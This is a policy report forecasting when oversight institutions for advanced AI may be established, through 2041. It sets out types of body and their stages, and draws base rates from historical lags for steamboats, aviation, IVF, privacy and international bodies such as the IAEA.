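# When institutions to oversee advanced AI may take shape: precedents, record so far and forecasts to 2041

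## What counts as an AI oversight institution, and when it exists

An AI oversight institution, or oversight body, is a public or publicly authorised organisation whose task is to test, supervise, license or inspect advanced AI or the companies that develop it. Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the term will cover different systems in 2036 than in 2026. Several governments already have bodies that test such models, and a few legislatures have passed laws on supervising the developers. In the United States, the federal approach at the end of 2026 is still voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that six chief executives signed with President Trump in September as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits.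 It also reports that advocacy groups and some industry leaders are pressing Congress to legislate.

A forecast of when working AI oversight will exist, whether by 2036 or by 2041, depends on which kind of institution counts and how developed it must be. Two forecasters who agree on every fact can still give dates years apart if one means a testing institute with an office and the other means a regulator that has issued a fine.

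### Five stages of establishment

A new body typically passes through some or all of these stages:

- *Announced*: a government or a lawmaker has publicly put the body forward.
- *Founded in law*: a statute, treaty or similar legal act creates the body, or gives its task to an existing agency.
- *Working*: the body has staff and a budget.
- *Empowered*: its binding powers are in force.
- *Enforcing*: it has taken its first binding decision.

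A California law shows how much an institution's start date depends on the test used. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that in September 2026 the state enacted SB 813, which lets a state agency designate private organisations as verifiers of AI systems. The law sets 2028 as the date for those designations and does not require any developer to have a system verified. The scheme therefore dates from 2026 if the test is founding in law, and from about 2028 if the test is a verifier that can start work. If the test is binding power over developers, the scheme will not meet it unless the legislature changes the law. An Illinois law of July 2026 does require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, but only from 2028, so the duty binds nobody for roughly the first year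 and a half.

Bodies also skip stages. Britain's testing institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023, and it operated without a statute giving it powers. By contrast, the federal charter authority that Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed in October 2026 counts only as announced. It would approve and oversee AI companies much as regulators charter banks, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a legislative framework, not yet an introduced bill.

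A body can also change its job while keeping its staff. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the British institute's mandate within 15 months, from broad AI safety towards national security. A forecasting question about whether "an AI safety regulator" exists in some year therefore needs resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide whether the answer is yes or no) that specify the body's function and the stage it must have reached, not just its name.

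### The main kinds of body and what each can compel

An evaluation institute is a government body that tests AI models but cannot compel developers. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe the early British, American and Japanese examples as technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced systems and no regulatory powers. The institutes mainly run safety evaluations, which test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or with chemical or biological weapons, how far it can act on its own, and whether its safeguards hold. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of powers kept the institutes small and spared them political trouble. This is a reason to expect evaluation institutes to appear earlier than other kinds of oversight institution.

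The drawback is that the British institute depends on companies' goodwill to see new models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The companies do not fully control that access either. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. A minister then said in October 2026 that the institute was testing the latest generation. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

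A regulator has the legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* makes the common argument for a specialised regulator, which is that existing agencies apply statutes written for an industrial economy, each in its own sector, and none is responsible across sectors. Under its proposal, a new agency would identify the risks, write codes of conduct with industry experts, check whether companies follow them and penalise those that do not.

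Regulators and evaluation institutes may run the same tests, but they differ in the legal authority behind their requests. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 tells US agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model, and it states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing. A House bill introduced on 10 November would make review compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an agency with full legal powers but too few reviewers would block few releases. For this reason, "working" and "empowered" need separate dates.

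An independent verification organisation is a private auditor that a government licenses or recognises to check AI developers. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes an early version of the idea, in which governments license several competing private regulators and withdraw the licence from those that perform poorly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes auditors who would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. These auditors cannot order a developer to do anything. Kalkar and colleagues make it a principle that findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and leave regulators, courts, insurers and buyers to decide what follows from them. Whether a developer must submit to an audit depends on the statute, as California and Illinois show.

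The start of private verification is also hard to date, because a verifier depends on others to designate it, certify its evaluators, validate its methods and collect its funding. Kalkar and colleagues observe that many of the bodies needed for these jobs do not exist yet or have no mandate to do them for AI. *Regulatory Markets* adds that the threat of losing a licence must be realistic, which requires a government with enough technical expertise to judge results. A state could therefore license its first verifier years before these conditions are met.

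A scientific panel brings experts together to establish what is known about a risk. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes one, called the Commission on Frontier AI, and compares it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The commission would build consensus on AI's opportunities and risks, while a separate governance organisation would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. A panel compels nobody, and it is not an oversight body under the strict definition because it does not test, supervise, license or inspect. Panels still matter to forecasters because governments give up little by agreeing to one, and a loosely worded question about "an international AI body" could resolve to yes on a panel alone.

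An international inspectorate checks whether states or companies keep to an agreement. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has limited powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains that inspectors report to the agency's board, which can refer a suspected breach to the UN Security Council, but the agency's own authority ends there. Even these powers took time to develop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) dates the agency to 1957 and the treaty that strengthened its role to 1968.

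*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) distinguishes two designs that newspapers tend to conflate. One body would monitor projects, meaning firms and their computing clusters, and might inspect them itself. The other would monitor and certify jurisdictions, modeled on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping. Because the second body needs national arrangements to certify, it can hardly operate fully until a fair number of countries have their own regulators.

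### Two meanings of "AI-enabled"

People use the phrase "AI-enabled institution" both for an institution that AI has made necessary, such as a regulator of model developers, and for one that uses AI in its own work, such as an inspectorate whose software sorts incident reports. One body can be both. The question of what will exist by 2036 or 2041 is mainly about the first kind, because lawmakers have to found and fund those institutions whatever tools their staff later use. AI tools might affect the timing more narrowly, by shortening the time between an agency's founding and its first useful work or by letting a small staff do more.

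### How to measure the delay

Past cases can help estimate how long a new oversight body takes to form, and the delay can be measured in two ways. The *technology lag* is the time from a technology's first practical use to the founding in law of a body that oversees it. The *shock lag* is the time from a triggering disaster or scandal to the founding in law of a body that answers it. If a technology comes into use in 1950, causes a terrible accident in 1985 and gets a supervisory agency by statute in 1987, the technology lag is 37 years and the shock lag is two. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one can make the same government look very slow or very quick.

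For advanced AI, neither clock has an agreed start. It is unclear which system should count as the first practical use, and whether the triggering event, a sudden and widely noticed harm or near miss that puts a problem on the political agenda, has already happened. Kalkar and colleagues say a series of breaches by AI agents prompted calls for better testing and reporting. If those breaches are the trigger, the shock clock started in 2026. If they are not, a forecaster has to estimate both when the trigger will come and how fast lawmakers will respond, and the two uncertainties roughly compound.

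A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and the *base rate* is how often, or how fast, the outcome occurred in that set. The forecast depends heavily on which set is chosen. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, the most popular comparison. Critics object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that non-state actors do much of the development. Hatz replies that the comparison has several uses that do not require close similarity, such as learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of borrowing ideas but not numbers, because the time an old case took is a guide to the new one only if the two are alike in whatever made lawmakers fast or slow. Several reference classes that roughly agree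 are more useful than a single one that seems to fit perfectly.

Such cases can be turned into a forecast using the *annual rate*, which is the chance per year that a body is founded, given that nobody has founded it yet. If the rate r stays constant, the chance of a founding within n years is 1 − (1 − r)^n. For example, a rate of 5 per cent a year gives a chance of about 40 per cent over ten years and 54 per cent over fifteen. Real rates are seldom constant. They probably rise after a disaster and fall when attention moves elsewhere, so r is best read as an average over the whole period.

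The easiest way to get the rate wrong is to count only bodies that exist. Histories of regulation are mostly histories of agencies, and a problem for which governments never created an agency leaves no founding date to look up. Suppose that there are three technologies in the world:

| Technology | Years waited so far | Body founded? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes |
| B | 20 | Yes |
| C | 30 | No |

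A simple average of the waits understates how long an institution takes to form, because it leaves out the waits that haven't ended. The average is 15 years for A and B, and adding C as though its wait were over raises it only to 20, though C may wait another decade or forever. A better method divides the number of foundings by all the years of waiting, including C's so far. This gives two foundings in 60 years, or about 3.3 per cent a year, compared with two in 30, or 6.7 per cent, for A and B alone. Including C therefore lowers the chance of a founding within fifteen years from about 64 per cent to about 40. Statisticians call a case like C *censored*, and the correction is routine in medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends.

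The correction requires judgment about which unfinished cases to add. A case belongs in the sample if people with some standing asked for a body and did not get one. Adding every unregulated technology would make governments look slower than they are, because most of those technologies never needed a supervisor. The international AI inspectorate belongs in the table next to C, because the UN Secretary-General, the Pope and several companies and states were among those who proposed one in mid-2023, and none existed more than three years later.

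## How long national regulators took after earlier technologies and disasters

Base rates for a national AI regulator have to come from other fields. The table below lists fourteen laws that created an oversight body or gave an existing one a new task. All are American except the law that created Britain's embryology authority. The median delay was about two years from the disaster that prompted the law, and 23 years from when the technology came into use. Both medians depend heavily on which event is chosen as the starting point.

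The triggering event in each row is the disaster that historians usually credit with creating demand for the law. Brackets mark technology lags for successor bodies, which were created when an earlier law already covered the technology. Where the table gives only years, a lag may be off by up to a year.

| Body or law | First practical use | Triggering event | Founding law | Opened | Technology lag (years) | Shock lag |
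|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local steamboat inspectors | 1807 | *Moselle* explosion, 25 Apr 1838 | 7 Jul 1838 | No office | 31 | 73 days |
| Supervising steamboat inspectors | 1807 | *Henry Clay* wreck, 28 Jul 1852 | 30 Aug 1852 | By Aug 1853 | (45) | 33 days |
| Steamboat Inspection Service, central office | 1807 | *Sultana* explosion, 27 Apr 1865 | 28 Feb 1871 | 1871 | (64) | 5.8 years |
| Interstate Commerce Commission (railways) | 1830 | None | 4 Feb 1887 | Mar 1887 | 57 | – |
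| Aeronautics Branch | 1903 | None | 20 May 1926 | 1926 | 23 | – |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | – | Stock market crash, 1929 | 1934 | 1934 | – | 5 years |
| Safety review of new drugs | – | Sulfanilamide deaths, 1937 | 1938 | Existing agency | – | 1 year |
| Civil Aeronautics Authority | 1903 | Knute Rockne air crash, 1931 | 1938 | 1938 | (35) | 7 years |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1945 | None | 1946 | 1947 | 1 | – |
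| Federal Aviation Agency | 1903 | Grand Canyon collision, 30 Jun 1956 | 23 Aug 1958 | 31 Dec 1958 | (55) | 2.1 years |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (UK) | 1978 | None | 1 Nov 1990 | 1 Aug 1991 | 12 | – |
| Chemical Safety Board | – | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | 1990 | 1998 | – | 6 years |
| Transportation Security Administration | 1903 | Attacks of 11 Sep 2001 | 19 Nov 2001 | 13 Feb 2002 | (98) | 69 days |
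| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | – | Financial crisis, 2008 | 2010 | 2011 | – | 2 years |

Ten of the laws followed a disaster or a crisis, by anywhere from 33 days to seven years. Six passed within about two years, and the other four took roughly five years or more.

Strictly defined, a technology lag counts only the first body for each technology, which leaves five cases, with lags of 1, 12, 23, 31 and 57 years. The one-year lag was for nuclear energy, which the US government had developed in secret and already owned, so Congress had to decide quickly who would run it. Excluding nuclear energy raises the median from 23 to 27 years.

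Federal regulation took longest to reach railways, and it came without a disaster. Farmers' movements had pushed several states into regulating railway rates in the 1870s. In 1886 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law and held that only Congress could regulate commerce between states, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. A Senate committee had been holding hearings since 1885, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, and Congress passed a law within months of the ruling. The National Archives page calls railways the first industry under federal regulation, although steamboat inspection had begun almost 50 years earlier. It also describes the railway law as not very effective in practice.

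### Steamboats: three laws in 33 years

Robert Fulton's *Clermont* entered service between New York City and Albany in 1807 and became the first American steamboat to make money. Within ten years, the first fatal boiler explosion occurred on the trial run of the *Washington*, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Officials then studied the problem for twenty years without legislating. Voulgaris, in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, records a Philadelphia council inquiry in 1817 that led to no regulation. In an 1832 report, a Senate committee doubted that Congress should decide how a vessel was powered, but it also proposed federal inspectors. President Jackson asked for legislation in 1833.

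Congress passed its first steamboat law after three boats exploded within three months in 1838 and killed more than 300 people. The law came 31 years after Fulton's launch. Voulgaris puts the wait at 25 years, but that span ends at a Senate report that preceded the law.

The 1838 Act required steamboat owners to have hulls inspected every year and boilers every six months. District judges appointed the inspectors, and the owners paid them five dollars a boiler (Short 1922, *Steamboat-Inspection Service*). A 2026 law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, identifies two faults in the Act. It never defined a safe boiler, so each inspector applied his own standard. It also barred anyone with a financial interest in making boilers or engines from serving as an inspector, which ruled out many of the people who understood the machinery. More than 700 people died in steamboat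 disasters between 1847 and 1852.

At least 70 people died on 28 July 1852 when the *Henry Clay*, which had about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked while racing a rival on the Hudson. Congress passed a new law 33 days later that restricted boiler materials, required pressure tests and introduced licences for pilots and engineers. Few legislatures could write such detailed rules in a month, so the wreck probably sped up a bill already in preparation. Nine supervising inspectors on federal salaries now oversaw the local ones. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* reported in August 1853 that the inspectors still lacked proper instruments.

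*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, an econometric study, finds that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first and that the 1838 law did not. It adds that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that federal research into boilers may have done more good than the rules. On this evidence, the United States had a steamboat inspectorate after 31 years but took 45 years to get one with a measurable effect.

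The service still had no director, and in 1855 a Treasury agent complained of "a body with nine heads". In April 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people on a legal capacity of 376, exploded on the Mississippi and killed about 1,700. Almost six years passed before the 1871 Act gave the service a central office in Washington and an inspector general to run it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* contends that steamboat safety needed no massive reform after that. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 1904 fire on the *General Slocum* in New York, which killed more than 1,000 people a month after the ship passed inspection.

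### Aviation: an industry that asked for rules

Fatal accidents were routine in early American aviation, but the first federal law on aviation safety came at the industry's request. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Brief History*, aviation leaders believed that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential unless the government improved and maintained safety standards. A 1925 airmail law had just helped make airlines profitable, so there were now companies that needed to reassure passengers. The Air Commerce Act of 20 May 1926 required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and enforce traffic rules. A new Aeronautics Branch took on the work.

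The same Act required the Secretary to foster air commerce, so one department both promoted and regulated the industry. Crashes in the following decade damaged confidence in the arrangement. One in 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, and led to public calls for more federal oversight. Another in 1935 killed a US senator. In 1938 Congress replaced the department's bureau with an independent authority that had its own accident investigators and could also regulate fares and routes.

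The 1958 Act shows that a shock lag of two years can leave out much of a law's history. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. FAA (2022), an official chronology, lists House hearings on the federal role in aviation just before the collision, which covered the organisation of aviation within the executive branch, among other subjects. Congress passed a first law on modernising the airways in 1957. Two more collisions, both between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958, according to the FAA's *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for an independent agency on 21 May, President Eisenhower urged Congress on 13 June to pass such a law, and he signed the Act on 23 August.

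The successful bill took 94 days to become law, so most of the two years passed before it was introduced. The Grand Canyon collision was only one cause of the Act. The FAA also credits other collisions and the approaching introduction of jet airliners.

Congress created a separate agency for aviation security 69 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The federal government had already overseen airlines for 75 years, so the 98-year technology lag in the table is a poor measure of how quickly lawmakers notice a new technology.

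### IVF: a commission before any disaster

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in Britain in July 1978. The procedure alarmed churches, newspapers and part of the medical profession, although no clinic had caused a catastrophe. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its terms of reference covered "recent and potential developments", as *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* notes, so the committee had to consider techniques that did not yet exist.

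The committee reported in July 1984 with 63 recommendations. Two of them shaped what followed: a ban on research on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation, and a statutory body to license clinics and laboratories. Parliament then took more than six years to pass the law. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here* (2023), a report of a talk by Peter Braude, an embryo researcher who lobbied MPs at the time, explains much of the delay. Opponents of embryo research backed a bill from Enoch Powell that would have made the research a crime. It passed its second reading in February 1985 by 238 votes to 66, but MPs who opposed the bill then made long speeches until it ran out of time.

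While Parliament argued, the Medical Research Council, a public funder, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up their own regulator, the Voluntary Licensing Authority, in March 1985. Its members normally visited a clinic or laboratory before deciding whether to license it, according to an archive catalogue, AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*. The founders meant the authority to last only until legislation arrived. It operated for more than five years, part of that time as the Interim Licensing Authority.

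The government consulted on a statutory body in December 1986, and 70 per cent of the replies supported the Warnock model. A White Paper followed in 1987. Braude thinks luck played some part in the final votes, because while Parliament was debating, a London team announced the first births from genetically tested embryos. The Act became law on 1 November 1990.

Ministers gave different start dates for the new authority. In Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament, one minister dated its first meeting to 4 October 1990, a few weeks before the Act passed. Another, in Hansard's *Embryology Authority*, said that it started work at Royal Assent in November. It could issue licences only from 1 August 1991. After the first birth, it took about seven years to establish a working voluntary body, twelve to pass the founding law and thirteen to bring binding powers into force.

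IVF is the closest of these cases to AI policy in one respect, because experts and officials expected trouble and prepared for it. The process was still slow because the legislation became tied to a moral dispute about embryos, but the preparation gave Parliament a detailed design to adopt and a working licensing system.

### Bodies without budgets, and scandals without laws

Congress authorised the Chemical Safety Board in 1990 to investigate industrial accidents, but the board did not begin work until 1998. Its shock lag is debatable. The table lists six years, measured from the 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people in India, to the board's authorisation. Measuring from the 1989 explosion at a Phillips plant in Texas would make the lag about one year.

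The excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled over in Chicago in July 1915, killing 812 people. Members of Congress introduced legislation in response, but Voulgaris reports that Congress took nearly 20 more years to approve it. The country already had a steamboat inspectorate, and more people died than in any of the 1838 explosions, so neither an existing agency nor a high death toll guarantees a quick response.

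Data privacy is the clearest recent case in which no new national regulator followed. In 2017 a breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the records of more than 140 million Americans. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Members of Congress introduced bills for a federal privacy agency in 2019 and 2020, but none passed, and more than eight years after the Facebook scandal there is still no such agency. The Federal Trade Commission brings privacy cases under its general consumer protection powers, and California's voters created a state privacy agency in 2020.

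Privacy resembles AI in that the companies are large and American, some of the harm is hard to see, and states have legislated while Congress has not. A forecaster who draws only on aviation will expect a faster federal response than one who gives privacy equal weight.

### From the founding law to a working regulator

Most bodies open within a year of the law that creates them, though the Chemical Safety Board took longer. The first known appointment to the railway commission was that of Thomas Cooley, a retired judge, whom President Cleveland chose 46 days after the Act, based on the date given by the Michigan Supreme Court Historical Society. The Transportation Security Administration took over its duties after 86 days and the Federal Aviation Agency after 130. The embryology authority took nine months, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau about a year.

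Several of the regulators that started quickly inherited most of what they needed. The Federal Aviation Agency took over its predecessor's staff and functions, and in January 1961 it had 40,000 employees. In Britain, the *Chair's letter* from the new embryology authority (HFEA) told existing treatment centres that they could carry on as if licensed until the authority had decided on their applications. A country with an AI evaluation institute could do something similar by making the institute's staff the core of a regulator. A country without existing staff to draw on should expect a longer delay, especially if its legislature grants the regulator's powers and funding in different years.

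The time needed to obtain adequate powers is much longer. Several of these technologies got a weak or compromised first law and a stronger settlement only a generation later:

| Field | First federal law | Later settlement | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats | 1838 | Central inspection service, 1871 | 33 |
| Railways | 1887 | Power to set maximum rates, 1906 | 19 |
| Food and drugs | 1906 | Safety review before sale, 1938 | 32 |
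| Aviation | 1926 | Independent safety agency, 1958 | 32 |
| Nuclear energy | 1946 | Regulator separate from the promoter, 1974 | 28 |

The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 did not require manufacturers to show that a medicine was safe before selling it. In 1937 a company dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

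These intervals are similar partly because of the end points chosen. Ending the aviation row at the 1938 Act would give 12 years, and ending the steamboat row at the 1852 Act would give 14. The British embryology law is a clear exception, since it made unlicensed work on embryos a crime from the start and Parliament did not thoroughly revise it until 2008. Even so, a first AI statute is weak evidence that a strong regulator is near. If a country passed its first AI law in 2026 and then followed the American pattern, it would reach the later settlement between 2045 and 2059.

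### How far the two medians can be trusted

Historians call a disaster the trigger because a law followed it, so the shock lag leaves out disasters that led to nothing. The *Ben Sherrod* burned and exploded on the Mississippi in 1837, killing more than 125 people. The *Moselle* disaster killed about as many a year later, but only the *Moselle* is credited with prompting a law. Three more steamboat explosions in 1858 and 1859 killed 175 people and led to no new law. People at the time could not have known which accident would be the last before Congress acted.

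Other defensible starting points give very different lags:

| Lag | Start used above | Result | Alternative start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, technology | Fulton's service, 1807 | 31 years | John Fitch's unprofitable service, 1790 | 48 years |
| Aviation, technology | First flight, 1903 | 23 years | Scheduled airlines, from 1925 | 1 year |
| IVF, technology | First birth, 1978 | 12 years | Robert Edwards's paper anticipating IVF, 1965 | 25 years |
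| IVF, technology | First birth, 1978 | 12 years | About 1,000 births worldwide, around 1985 | 5 years |
| Steamboats, shock | *Moselle*, 1838 | 73 days | First deadly explosion, 1816 | 22 years |
| Civil Aeronautics Authority, shock | Crash of 1931 | 7 years | Crash of 1935 | 3 years |
| Federal Aviation Agency, shock | Collision of 1956 | 2.1 years | Collisions of spring 1958 | Under 6 months |

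The technology median depends heavily on the starting point. It falls from 23 years to 5 if the count starts at mass use for aviation and IVF and the other three cases stay the same. Mass use is arguably the better starting point, since few people need protection from a technology that only its inventors use. But it is harder to date, and a forecaster who knows the answer can easily choose a threshold to fit it.

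The shock median is somewhat more robust. Adding the *Eastland* at about 20 years and the privacy scandal at more than eight raises it from two years to about three and a half. It stays there no matter when, or whether, Congress creates a privacy agency, because that wait is already in the upper half of the list. If the steamboat wait is also counted from 1816, the median rises to about five and a half years. Six of the original ten cases come from two industries, steamboats and aviation, so the sample is effectively smaller than ten. All ten are also American, and a parliamentary government with a secure majority might move faster than Congress.

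Past lags may not apply to a technology that spreads as fast as AI. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that slow diffusion once gave society time to adjust, citing the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe. On this view, AI allows no such buffer. The argument shows that a long delay would do more damage now, but not that legislatures will act any faster. The shock lags in the table have no clear trend. Congress took 33 days in 1852, 69 days in 2001, and about two years in both 1958 and 2010. Technology lags look shorter in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but that comparison rests on five cases.

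The technology lag does little to narrow the forecast for a US federal AI regulator. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a lag of 5 years points to 2027, IVF's 12 years to 2034 and the median of 23 years to 2045. Both 2036 and 2041 fall inside that range. If the breaches by AI agents in 2026 prove to be the trigger, the shock lag gives a narrower range, with medians of two to five and a half years pointing to a founding law between 2028 and about 2032. But the breaches could also be an early warning like the 1816 explosion, which led to no federal law for 22 years.

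## How long international bodies took to form and to gain powers

A legislature can create a national regulator by passing one law, but an international body usually needs many governments to agree on a text and then ratify it at home. The text binds them only once it enters into force, which may be years after they sign. The table below covers eleven international bodies and treaties. "First real use of powers" means the first inspection if the arrangement provides for inspections, and otherwise the nearest equivalent. The waits are differences between calendar years, so any of them may be off by up to a year.

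| Body or treaty | Proposal | Signature or agreement | Entry into force or start | First real use of powers | Years from proposal to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | 1944 | 1944 | 1947 | First standards, 1948 | 3 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1953, after a failed plan in 1946 | 1956 | 1957 | First inspection, 1962 | 4 (11 from 1946) |
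| Nuclear test-ban treaty | 1954 | 1996 | Not in force | No on-site inspections | Over 70 so far |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1968 | 1970 | First agreement to inspect all of a country's nuclear material, 1972 | 12 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | No inspections | 6 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1974 (scientists' warning) | 1987 | 1989 | First limits on chemicals, 1989 | 15 |
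| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 1980 (start of talks) | 1993 | 1997 | First inspections, 1997 | 17 |
| START I, on US and Soviet nuclear arms | 1982 (start of talks) | 1991 | 1994 | First inspections, 1995 | 12 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 | First report, 1990 | 1 |
| Financial Stability Board | 2008 | 2009 | 2009 | First peer review, 2010 | 1 |
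| New START, successor to START I | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | First inspections, 2011 | 2 |

The median wait is six years if the test-ban treaty counts as the longest. The median is 12 years for the six arrangements that let inspectors into a country (the atomic energy agency, the chemical weapons body, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the test-ban treaty and the two START treaties) and three years for the other five. Neither group's median changes if the atomic energy agency's wait starts in 1946, or if the ozone treaty's starts with the opening of talks in 1982, but the 1946 start alone raises the overall median to 11. Both groups are small. As with the national regulators, the list leaves out most proposals that came to nothing, so the medians are probably too low.

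### The atomic energy agency: a failed plan and a smaller one

The first plan for an international nuclear authority was far more ambitious than the agency that exists today. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not reliably police nuclear industries that governments ran themselves. It proposed that an international authority own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to a United Nations commission that June. He added that the authority should be able to punish violators and that no great power should be able to veto its decisions.

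In *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Fischer stresses how much power the Baruch Plan would have taken from governments. He was a South African diplomat who helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there for 25 years. The Soviet Union regarded its veto as essential and was already trying to build a bomb as fast as it could. It proposed the reverse order, with states destroying all nuclear weapons within three months and discussing controls afterwards. The US Congress passed a law that summer against sharing information on industrial uses of nuclear energy until effective safeguards existed.

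The Soviet Union made another offer in 1947, proposing national reports and inspections similar to those that many countries accepted twenty years later, but also covering the two superpowers. The United States and its allies thought the controls too weak. The commission ended its work in 1949 after 200 sessions. Some of the studies that Hatz reviewed also attribute the failure to secrecy and American domestic politics, and one concludes that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make the American lead permanent.

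By 1953 several of these conditions had changed. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952, so the United States no longer had a monopoly to protect. Stalin died in March 1953, a few weeks after Dwight Eisenhower became president. American companies feared losing reactor sales to British and Canadian rivals. US officials had concluded that it was too late to verify whether either superpower had hidden a stock of weapons, which made full disarmament under inspection look unattainable.

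On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the UN General Assembly, under which the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an agency to distribute for peaceful uses. He recommended it partly because it could begin "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of a worldwide inspection system.

The talks to create the International Atomic Energy Agency took less than three years. The Soviet Union was dismissive at first, and in May 1954 the United States told it that the agency would go ahead with or without Soviet participation. Eight countries, several of them chosen because they produced uranium, began negotiating a draft statute in early 1955. The Soviet Union agreed to join the talks that July. A group of twelve countries then settled the statute in eight weeks in early 1956, and 81 countries approved it unanimously in October.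 It entered into force on 29 July 1957.

The agency came into being quickly because governments gave up so little. A member's only legal obligation on joining was to pay its share of the budget. It had to accept inspections only if it asked for them or received nuclear help through the agency. The fuel bank at the centre of Eisenhower's speech never worked. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. Fischer, in *Looking back*, counts four main tasks that Eisenhower intended for the agency and finds that by 1957 none was likely to be carried out soon.

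The United States, the IAEA's largest backer, also bypassed the agency. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries, initially under American safeguards. In 1958 it let Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European states, inspect its own members, which kept the IAEA's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. The American representative on the agency's board had warned that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished", but the State Department cared more about binding West Germany into a united Western Europe.

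### From the first inspection to comprehensive ones

Nuclear safeguards are the accounts, measurements and inspections used to verify that material stays in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency approved its first safeguards in January 1959, for one small research reactor in Japan and its fuel. Two years later it adopted a general system, but only for reactors that produced up to 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research and experimental ones.

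The rules for inspectors, which followed in June 1961, were restrictive. Governments received at least a week's notice and the inspectors' names. They could reject an inspector, choose the airport and the route, and send officials along. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, verifying the design of a research reactor in Norway that produced almost no power.

Soviet diplomats had compared safeguards to a spider's web for trapping developing countries, but in 1963 Moscow began to support them. Fischer (2007) gives three probable reasons: the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis; the quarrel with China, which Moscow had helped to build a bomb; and above all worry about West Germany's nuclear programme. The agency could then extend safeguards to reactors of any size, and by 1968 to almost every type of nuclear plant.

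IAEA safeguards applied only to particular plants and supplies. According to *IAEA and International Safeguards*, a state could legally run an undeclared plant that it had built itself, with no inspections. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in facilities outside safeguards, although the agency was inspecting other facilities in the country.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed most of this gap for the countries that joined it. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The agency's board approved the new comprehensive safeguards system in 1971.

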